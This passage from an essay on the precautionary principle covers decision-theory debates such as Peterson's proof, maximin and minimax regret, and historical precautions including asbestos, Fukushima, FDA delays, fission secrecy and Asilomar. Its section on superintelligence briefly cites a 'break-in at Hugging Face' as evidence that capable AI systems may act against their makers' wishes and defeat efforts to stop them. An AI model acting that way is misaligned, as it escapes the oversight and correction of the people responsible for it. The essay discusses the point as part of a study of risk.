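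Sachs's reply answers the charge of paralysis, because a burden of proof does lead to a decision. But drug approval is also one of Sunstein's examples of precaution that leads to deaths. The presumption favours patients whom an unsafe drug would harm over those who need a drug still in trials, and Sachs needs a separate argument to justify that preference.

Steel's reply deals with cases in which both options could do serious harm. He holds that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat. It must be consistent, so the version of the principle used to justify it cannot also forbid it. It should also be efficient, so regulators should prefer the cheaper of two consistent precautions. Suppose a government restricts any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism, and it bans nuclear power because a reactor can melt down. If coal plants would replace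 the reactors, the ban is inconsistent, because burning coal could plausibly lead to a climate catastrophe. If wind and solar power could replace them, the ban may well be consistent. If no precaution is consistent, Steel would try a version of the principle that requires stronger evidence of harm.

A strong version of the precautionary principle can recommend one option over another. But to apply it, officials must predict what would happen after a ban, and they may know as little about that as about the original danger.

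Critics sometimes add that the weak versions avoid paralysis only by being trivial, because everyone already agrees that action doesn't require complete proof. Sunstein calls them a truism, but he also cites a survey in which nearly one in five Americans opposed any costly steps on global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Steel points out that even a weak version limits the methods officials can use. If uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, they can't insist on a cost-benefit analysis that can't produce an answer without probabilities.

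### Peterson's proof of incoherence

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published two proofs that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the more powerful of them. It concerns a person who knows the possible outcomes and can say which are more likely, but has no exact probabilities. Some outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson sets four conditions:

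- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the person should prefer the other. This applies only when neither chance is negligible.
- **Trade-offs.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a somewhat worse, non-fatal one becomes more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
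- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the person does not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** The person can rank all the options without going round in circles.

Peterson proved that no decision rule can satisfy all four conditions. He thought the last three were reasonable, so he rejected the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing, though he allowed that it might still guide people's beliefs.

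An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows the source of the conflict. The table gives the chance of each payoff under two options. Suppose that only the payoff of −10 is fatal.

| Option | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mild | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Both options average zero, so a person who cares only about the average will be indifferent between them. The trade-off condition implies that everyone is indifferent between some such pair. But the bold option is more likely to be fatal, so the precaution condition requires preferring the mild one. Nobody can be indifferent between the options and also prefer the mild one, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

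Boyer-Kassem makes three objections to the proof. One is that it applies only when people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when people can't, as with CFCs. This objection does little to defend the principle, because the usual versions also apply only after somebody has thought of the harm.

He also argues that an advocate of precaution would never accept the trade-off condition. Peterson himself says the intuition behind the principle is that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even when the potential benefit is enormous. Someone who believes this already denies that a better chance of ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, so we should expect the two conditions to clash.

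His remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a repair team must fix a leak in a nuclear plant. One method has a 10 per cent chance of killing the team in a single way. The other could kill them in five different ways, each with a chance of 4 per cent. Any sensible person would choose the method with a 10 per cent total risk over the one with 20 per cent. But 10 is more than 4, so Peterson's condition favours the more dangerous method. (The percentages are illustrative, since Boyer-Kassem's version has none.)

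In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves a stronger result that avoids much of this criticism. His precaution condition covers only options that each have a single catastrophic outcome, so the leak is no longer a counterexample. He also drops the ordering and dominance conditions and lets people treat some outcomes as incomparable. The only trade-off he assumes is that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, a person may choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

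An advocate of precaution can still deny that any such pair exists. This denial is hard to believe if a catastrophe means a thousand deaths, because governments build dams above towns to generate electricity. It is easier to believe if a catastrophe means human extinction. The proofs therefore count against giving precaution absolute priority over every benefit, but not against giving the chance of catastrophe a very large weight that some benefits could still outweigh.

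### The many-gods problem

What Manson called the "catastrophe principle" requires precautions against any catastrophe that is merely possible. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson's objection is that a precaution might always cause a catastrophe itself, so the principle also requires precautions against the precaution. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence because it might conceivably kill everybody must admit that the ban might conceivably do so too, for example if only a superintelligence could have stopped some future plague. Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might lead to eternal punishment has the same problem, since there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

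The standard reply is to count only threats with a plausible mechanism. This excludes most threats from imaginary gods. The story of a plague that only superintelligence could stop has part of a mechanism, since pandemics do happen, but it also needs reasons to think that nothing less would work. Once both sides have to give such reasons, their stories are no longer equally plausible.

It is less clear how strong the reasons must be. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, discuss the natural idea that a graver harm should require less evidence. Without a limit, this idea brings back the many-gods problem. Suppose a regulator acts whenever the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths exceeds 100. She would act on a disaster that would kill 1,000 people only if its chance were above 10 per cent. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people,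 she would act on any chance above 1 in 80 million, and somebody could claim a chance that high for almost any story about the end of the world.

Regulators usually ignore risks below some tiny probability, which they call *de minimis* risks. But they can do this only if they can tell that the probability is tiny, and the precautionary principle is meant for cases where they can't. Requiring a plausible mechanism for the harm may therefore work better than requiring a minimum probability, because scientists can often judge whether a mechanism fits what they know without putting a number on it.

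Carter and Peterson also ask who decides how grave a harm is. In 2012, the discovery of a spider thought to be extinct stopped work on a $15 million Texas highway project for several weeks. Environmentalists and builders disagreed deeply about how much the spider mattered, so they would also disagree about how much evidence of danger to require. This problem is much smaller for human extinction, which almost everyone considers grave.

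### Maximin and minimax regret

A decision rule would have to determine which option to take once the threats are listed. The usual candidate for a precautionary rule is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. The table recasts numbers from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy as a farmer's harvests in tonnes.

| Wheat variety | Wet year | Dry year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 7 | 6 |
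| New | 15 | 5 |

The old variety's worst harvest is 6 tonnes and the new one's is 5, so a farmer who follows maximin plants the old variety. Suppose she knows that the chance of a dry year is 1 per cent. The old variety averages 6.99 tonnes and the new one 14.9. Giving up nearly 8 tonnes a year to avoid a rare loss of one tonne is absurd. The new variety has the higher average as long as the chance of a dry year is below 8 in 9. Maximin makes sense here only if losing that one tonne would matter a great deal, for example if her family can live on 6 tonnes but would starve on 5.

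A person using minimax regret works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, then picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The farmer would miss out on 8 tonnes by planting the old variety in a wet year but only 1 tonne by planting the new one in a dry year, so she plants the new variety. This rule needs more information than maximin, because she must be able to measure the differences between outcomes as well as rank them.

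Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, devised a case in which the two rules disagree about a real precaution. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

| Option | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
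| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin the authorities do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Under minimax regret they add the iron, because the most they could regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin and would leave the lake alone. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Both choices are cautious in some reasonable sense of the word.

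The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that nobody needs maximin, because people can treat outcomes with unknown probabilities as equally likely and choose the best average, which leads to the same choices wherever maximin is sensible. But in the lake example, the averages depend on how people divide up the possibilities. If each of the three opinions has a chance of one third, adding iron averages −9 and doing nothing averages −8. Someone could instead start with two opinions, that the iron will decide the lake's fate or that it will make no difference, and give each a chance of one half. If they split the second half equally between recovery and death, adding iron averages −8 and doing nothing −9, so the recommendation reverses although nobody has learned anything about the lake. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the mistake of treating real uncertainty like the known odds in a casino.

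Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. A person would keep every option that has the best average on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then choose cautiously among them. A farmer who puts the chance of a dry year somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent would keep only the new variety, leaving the cautious rule nothing to decide. For the lake, both options remain, because each is best if a different opinion is right. If the cautious rule is maximin, the authorities then do nothing. This approach avoids the absurd result with the wheat while still allowing caution where the evidence can't settle the question.

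### Gardiner's conditions and superintelligence

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He drew on conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls had suggested. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, maximin is reasonable when all four of these hold:

- People can't know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely.
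- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The farmer with a 1 per cent chance of drought does not meet the conditions for applying the principle, because she knows the probabilities and cares about the 8 extra tonnes. Gardiner thinks that buying insurance does meet them, and that disputes over climate policy are mostly about whether they hold. Suppose the choice is between building superintelligence as soon as possible and waiting until researchers know how to control it.

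Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the probabilities are very unreliable. Roser would still use the best estimate available, but Gardiner's condition allows for unreliable estimates, so it is probably met.

People care about the gains from superintelligence, which might cure diseases. A patient who would die during a delay has a strong interest in those cures. Stewart mentions AI as a case where it is hard to tell whether slowing research would help prevent extinction or delay a better life for millions. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A person could then value the cures highly and still meet the condition, but would have to refuse trade-offs, and Peterson's proof is an argument against such refusals. The length of the delay also matters,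 because holding back for ten years postpones the gains without necessarily losing them.

Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and holding back might not do that. If one country holds back, extinction is still possible because another country could go ahead, or through nuclear war or an engineered virus. The worst case is then the same for both options, and maximin favours neither. Holding back may make extinction less likely, but that argument depends on probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without. A worldwide agreement could meet the condition more easily, but only if the threats it leaves in place are much less severe.

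Whether the worst case is realistic depends on how it would happen. The break-in at Hugging Face supports only one part of that account, that capable systems may act against their makers' wishes. People who think no system could defeat human efforts to stop it will reject the argument at this point, even if they accept maximin.

Minimax regret favors caution under some valuations of the outcomes. If a disaster counts as −1,000, a success as +100 and holding back as 0, the largest possible regret is 1,000 for building and 100 for holding back, so the rule favors holding back. The answer reverses if the gain from success is larger than the loss from disaster. Few people would value success that highly unless they expected superintelligence to prevent extinction from some other cause.

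Philosophers have also criticised Gardiner's conditions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that his principle does not match people's intuitions about the central cases, and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation do better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) challenges the emphasis on unknown probabilities. It argues that a better basis for worst-case reasoning is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. A risk-avoidant person could oppose a gamble with a known 5 per cent chance of extinction, even though Gardiner's test would not apply.

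### Unforeseen benefits

The harms discussed so far are ones that somebody has imagined, but the argument from surprise also appeals to harms that nobody has imagined. One objection is that caution prevents unforeseen benefits as well as unforeseen harms. If nobody knows what a technology will do, nobody has reason to expect its unforeseen effects to do more harm than good, or the reverse. A regulator who had held back Fleming's mould until researchers understood it fully would have delayed penicillin. Sachs quotes a version of this complaint from the law professor Jonathan Adler, who says that the precautionary principle "turns a blind eye" to the harms of lacking new technology.

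The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on ignorance alone, but it can fail when the stakes are unequal. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, losing 90 per cent of one's income hurts about 3.6 times as much as gaining 90 per cent helps, so a gamble with equal chances of each is a bad one. Sunstein treats the fear of losses as a bias that leads people to overlook benefits, but this asymmetry makes some of that fear reasonable. The asymmetry is largest for extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy later benefits.

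Unequal stakes don't always favour caution, because an unforeseen benefit might prevent an extinction, for example by giving people a way to deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic. A defender of caution has to show that the technology is more likely to cause an extinction than to prevent one, and that takes evidence about the technology.

Another reply is that people can respond to surprises. They can spread an unexpected benefit, as doctors did with penicillin, and they can often stop an unexpected harm. If they can do both, surprises should do more good than harm on balance, which is a reason to go ahead. This argument fails when people can't stop the harm in time, as with CFCs. So ignorance of a technology's effects can be a reason for or against going ahead, depending on whether people would be able to correct a mistake.

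Some philosophers defend caution by appealing to duty. Stephen John argues that governments have a stronger obligation not to harm people than to benefit them, so a harmful regulatory decision is worse than one that forgoes a benefit. This argument would support caution even if the expected harms and benefits were equal. It is less convincing when a government blocks a medicine that patients want, because those patients could reasonably say it has harmed them.

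Some resistance to new technology may come from status quo bias, a preference for whatever exists now. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this bias, in a paper about using medicine to raise human intelligence. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering intelligence would be bad should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. A good explanation might be that people have adapted to the present level, that the change itself would be expensive, or that moving in either direction is risky.

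The same test applies to the pace of AI research. Someone who opposes both slowing it down and doubling its speed should explain why today's pace is right. That pace depends on investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies, and nobody chose it because it was safe. The test counts mainly against defenders of the current pace, rather than people who want faster or slower progress, although the defenders could reply that changing the pace would be disruptive.

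Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test", in which an outside event changes something and people must decide whether to change it back. An earthquake might, for example, destroy half of the world's advanced chip factories and slow AI research for several years while laboratories and governments adjust. Someone who opposes a deliberate slowdown today should want to pay for new factories to restore the old pace. If they would rather keep the slower pace, their objection to a deliberate slowdown may be little more than attachment to the current speed.

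## What past precautions achieved and what they cost

Governments have ignored some warnings and overreacted to others, and researchers have tried to measure the damage from both mistakes. Public-health specialists have mostly studied cases where warnings were ignored, while economists have mostly studied precautions that did harm. Neither group drew a random sample, so their findings depend partly on how they chose their cases.

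### Asbestos

For its 2001 volume of case studies, the European Environment Agency asked contributors when the first credible warning of each hazard came, what the authorities did about it, what that cost, and what others could learn. The agency chose fourteen well-known hazards that scientists already understood and that had all turned out to be harmful, so the collection can't show how often warnings are right. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joseph Farman, who reported the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases, and Morris Greenberg, who helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases, co-wrote the one on asbestos.

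Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked his story. In 1906 Murray told a government inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

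In 1930 a government study of 363 British asbestos workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them and in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked mesothelioma to exposures that seemed to have lasted only months. Britain banned all asbestos in 1998.

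Gee and Greenberg expect asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the 35 years or so from 2000. They also cite an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace commissioned that estimate, which leaves out the cost of doing without asbestos. Asbestos insulated boilers, lined brakes and slowed fires in theatres, but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries were using mineral wool in the 1940s.

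The precautions each warning justified depended on what people knew at the time. Deane's report was a good reason to control dust and investigate, but it did not justify banning asbestos, which was a useful material, and nobody in 1898 could have known about mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict dust control against asbestosis would have reduced the later cancers too. This is a good argument for precaution under ignorance, because acting against a known harm can limit an unknown one with the same cause.

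Asbestos diseases appear ten to forty years after exposure, and dust levels were usually falling. At any time, manufacturers could therefore say that the sick workers had been exposed to the higher dust levels of the past and that present conditions were safe. Nobody could refute this for another twenty years, and by then manufacturers could make the same claim about the conditions of that time.

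### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. People recommended an American publication with about 25 examples but declined to write up the strongest half-dozen. The agency's 2013 volume included a proper search for such cases, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner. It builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

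Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive. They accepted a case only if a regulator had restricted something or taken another protective measure, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. For that evidence, they relied on international expert panels where possible, then national ones, then journal articles.

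About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged some mountain forests. In another third the evidence was still uncertain. In others, no regulator had acted, as with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, or the critics had considered only one of several dangers. Only four cases met the definition:

- the vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976
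- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs
- extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return

The swine flu campaign was the most harmful of these. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million for enough vaccine for everybody. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected this during a break in a meeting because distribution would take too long. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and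 some people died as a result of the campaign.

Storing the 1976 swine flu vaccine would have left the option of using it later. Opponents of storing it had some reason to worry that doses would reach people too late, since in 1957 an epidemic arrived when only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients. Vaccinating immediately was therefore a reasonable bet given the evidence in March 1976, but the case for continuing weakened as months passed without an outbreak.

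Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false positives, found that only four were real, and concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced. Most of the 88 came from four works on unfounded scares and similar subjects, so the review shows that most of the critics' favourite examples were poor. It does not measure how often precautions prove unnecessary. To estimate that, someone would have to list precautions without regard to whether anybody had complained about them, then check each one.

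Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review often classified a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, it counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason, and it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. With such criteria, the review could classify a nonexistent risk as real, so it would find few false positives even if there were many.

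The difficulty of proving safety also lowers the count of unnecessary precautions. Proving the absence of harm is so hard that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, had placed only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. An unnecessary precaution can therefore stay among the uncertain cases for decades. Hansen and Tickner listed mobile phones as an unsettled case. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phone use and brain cancer, so a repeat of their analysis might classify phones differently.

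### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

A precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good, and counting false positives does not capture this. Hansen and Tickner decided that the halt to American nuclear construction was not a false positive, partly because reactor accidents are a real risk and partly because high building costs had stopped most of the orders. Neither reason settles whether the energy sources that replaced nuclear power killed more people than the reactors would have.

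Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) tried to answer this question for Japan in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. An earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and within 14 months all of the country's reactors had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. Imported coal, gas and oil replaced it, and household electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. The increases were mostly larger in regions that had relied heavily on reactors. Because regulators set prices according to the companies' costs, the economists could assume that changes in household demand had not caused the increases.

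The economists used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities. A 10 per cent price rise cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent after two months, and by more in winter than in summer. Cold weather increased deaths, mainly from heart disease and strokes, and the increase was larger where electricity had become more expensive. The economists used these two relationships to estimate about 320 extra deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The 21 cities have 28 per cent of the population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

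For comparison, they cite a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection that radiation will eventually kill about 130 people. They conclude that closing the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

This comparison is wrong because closing the other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The closure should be judged by the accidents it prevented, and that makes it look worse. The Fukushima toll on these figures is 1,362 deaths, so the closure would have had to prevent more than three accidents of that size in four years to save as many lives as it took. Few people would have put the risk nearly that high. The Fukushima meltdown also made towns uninhabitable, but the fuel that replaced the closed reactors' power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year.

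The 1,232 evacuation deaths also resulted from a precaution. Moving frail people in a hurry was itself deadly, though the evacuation presumably prevented some radiation deaths. Nobody can observe how many.

The figure of 4,500 is uncertain because it was calculated as if the whole country had the same weather and responded to prices in the same way as the big cities, although many northern households heat with kerosene or gas. Oil was also expensive in 2012 for reasons unrelated to Japan, so the closure did not cause all of the price increase. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The abstract of the published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

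He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the campaigns that urged people to use less power after the accident. They also found extra deaths, mainly on very hot days, when people followed the government's advice and used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found that price had little effect in summer. The two studies are compatible because one measures the response to price and the other the response to persuasion, but it would be wrong to add their totals without checking for overlap.

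Japan's reactor closure is a good case study because it was sudden, large and uneven across regions, but those features also make it a poor guide to precautions in general. Closing the reactors gradually, and replacing their output before raising electricity prices, would have avoided many of the deaths.

### Delayed medicines

The US decision on thalidomide was a success for caution. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug as a sedative until its maker supplied better safety data, and the FDA never approved it for that use. Thalidomide caused roughly 10,000 cases of severe birth defects worldwide, most of them in Europe, where it was already on sale. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe.

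Economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the years before and after the 1962 US drug law. The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs would mostly have been ineffective. But new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, so the American law can't explain the whole fall.

A later change that sped up drug reviews gives better evidence. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. On extreme assumptions, all the drugs from that period that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life. The estimate counts the harm from both delaying useful drugs and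 approving unsafe ones over a whole class of decisions, which neither the late-lessons volumes nor the Japanese study does. It shows that reviews were too slow before 1992, but not that reviewers should demand less evidence, because the FDA had mostly changed how quickly it read the evidence.

Regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of going without a useful one, and calculated the best chance to accept for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual rule. The right amount of caution therefore depends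 on how harmful the disease is without the new treatment.

### Secrecy about fission

Some scientists have held back their own work. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because well-kept secrets rarely get into the history books. The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle wrote that he had hidden his discoveries about poisons and explosives even from his closest friends. Nobody can say how many others did the same without mentioning it.

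Leo Szilard's campaign began within weeks of the news that uranium nuclei could split. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs. He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and he would send a cable if they agreed.

No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in Nature that fission released neutrons. Szilard's group at Columbia had found the same thing and asked the Physical Review to hold the group's papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris a formal proposal to withhold such results, and leading British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot's team answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already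 reported related work from Washington. Joliot then cabled that he favoured publishing. The Columbia papers appeared in mid-April, so this attempt at secrecy lasted about two months.

On 22 April the Paris team reported in Nature that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. Two groups of German scientists wrote to their government within days, and officials in Berlin held a first meeting about uranium on 29 April. The article also prompted the physicist George Thomson to press the British government to secure uranium.

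The war changed physicists' minds about secrecy. In October 1939 Joliot himself deposited a description of a chain reaction in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. In the United States, the trigger was a June 1940 paper on neptunium, the element after uranium. The paper alarmed British physicists because it pointed towards a second bomb material. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Nearly all authors complied, since the submission date still established their priority. The arrangement lasted until the end of the war, when the bomb was no longer a secret, and journals printed many of the withheld papers in 1946.

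The second attempt probably kept Germany from learning Fermi and Szilard's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite in 1941, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because the German army also considered the cost of purifying graphite. The secrecy also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had vanished from the journals, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

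### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's 1939 decision illustrates a general problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgement, someone is likely to take it even if most of them think it harmful. The person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits.

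Suppose that five physicists have made the same discovery and that publishing it would be a mistake. Each judges the matter separately and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking publication safe. All five keep quiet with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that somebody publishes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Each of the five physicists is right four times out of five, yet the group gets the wrong result about two times out of three. A group of ten would get it wrong 89 per cent of the time. If the five voted and followed the majority, they would get it wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake.

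Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can talk to the others first, defer to a group decision, or act alone only on much stronger evidence than they would otherwise need. Each of the five would have to cut their own chance of a wrong publication to about 4.4 per cent to bring the group's chance back to 20 per cent.

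The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all five read the same misleading article, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one publishes falls back towards 20 per cent. It also assumes that publication is wrong. If publication would be beneficial, a lone dissenter does good, and Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that a good deal of past progress came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed.

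Joliot fits the model imperfectly. He had predicted explosive chain reactions in his Nobel speech, so he did not think fission harmless. He thought the secret was already out, and he also had a personal reason to publish, since a rival team would otherwise get the credit. It is unclear whether he was wrong to publish. His papers alerted Germany, which did not build a bomb, but they also alerted Britain, whose calculations later convinced the Americans that a bomb was feasible. Still, the case shows that the ban was fragile, because it needed every capable laboratory to agree and one refusal ended it.

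The same arithmetic can make groups too cautious. If any one of five regulators can block a useful medicine, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 67 per cent.

### The Asilomar moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 the technique became much easier, and participants at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger.

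Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 he and ten other leading scientists, including James Watson, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force and nobody inspected the laboratories, but as far as anyone knows, they all complied.

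The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, made the recommendations a condition of its grants.

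Researchers learned little during the seven-month moratorium and got most of their useful evidence from experiments they ran afterwards under the new safeguards. For example, they gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA since, so the early rules may well have guarded against a danger that did not exist. Watson came to regret signing the letter.

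The precautions were a fairly light burden. Scientists lost seven months and then had extra expenses for some years, but the precautions also gave politicians less reason to impose harsher ones. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, still halted some of the work for several months starting in 1976.

Compliance was easy because few laboratories had the skill, they shared a handful of funders, and everyone expected the stop to be short. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons, and the letter did not stop it.

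### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to see whether they could become more infectious or more deadly, which is called gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked them to leave key details out of their papers, then changed its mind. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year while governments reviewed their rules.

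Laboratory safety lapses prompted the American government's own pause. In the summer of 2014 a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, a shipment contained H5N1 by mistake, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants for such work to pause voluntarily.

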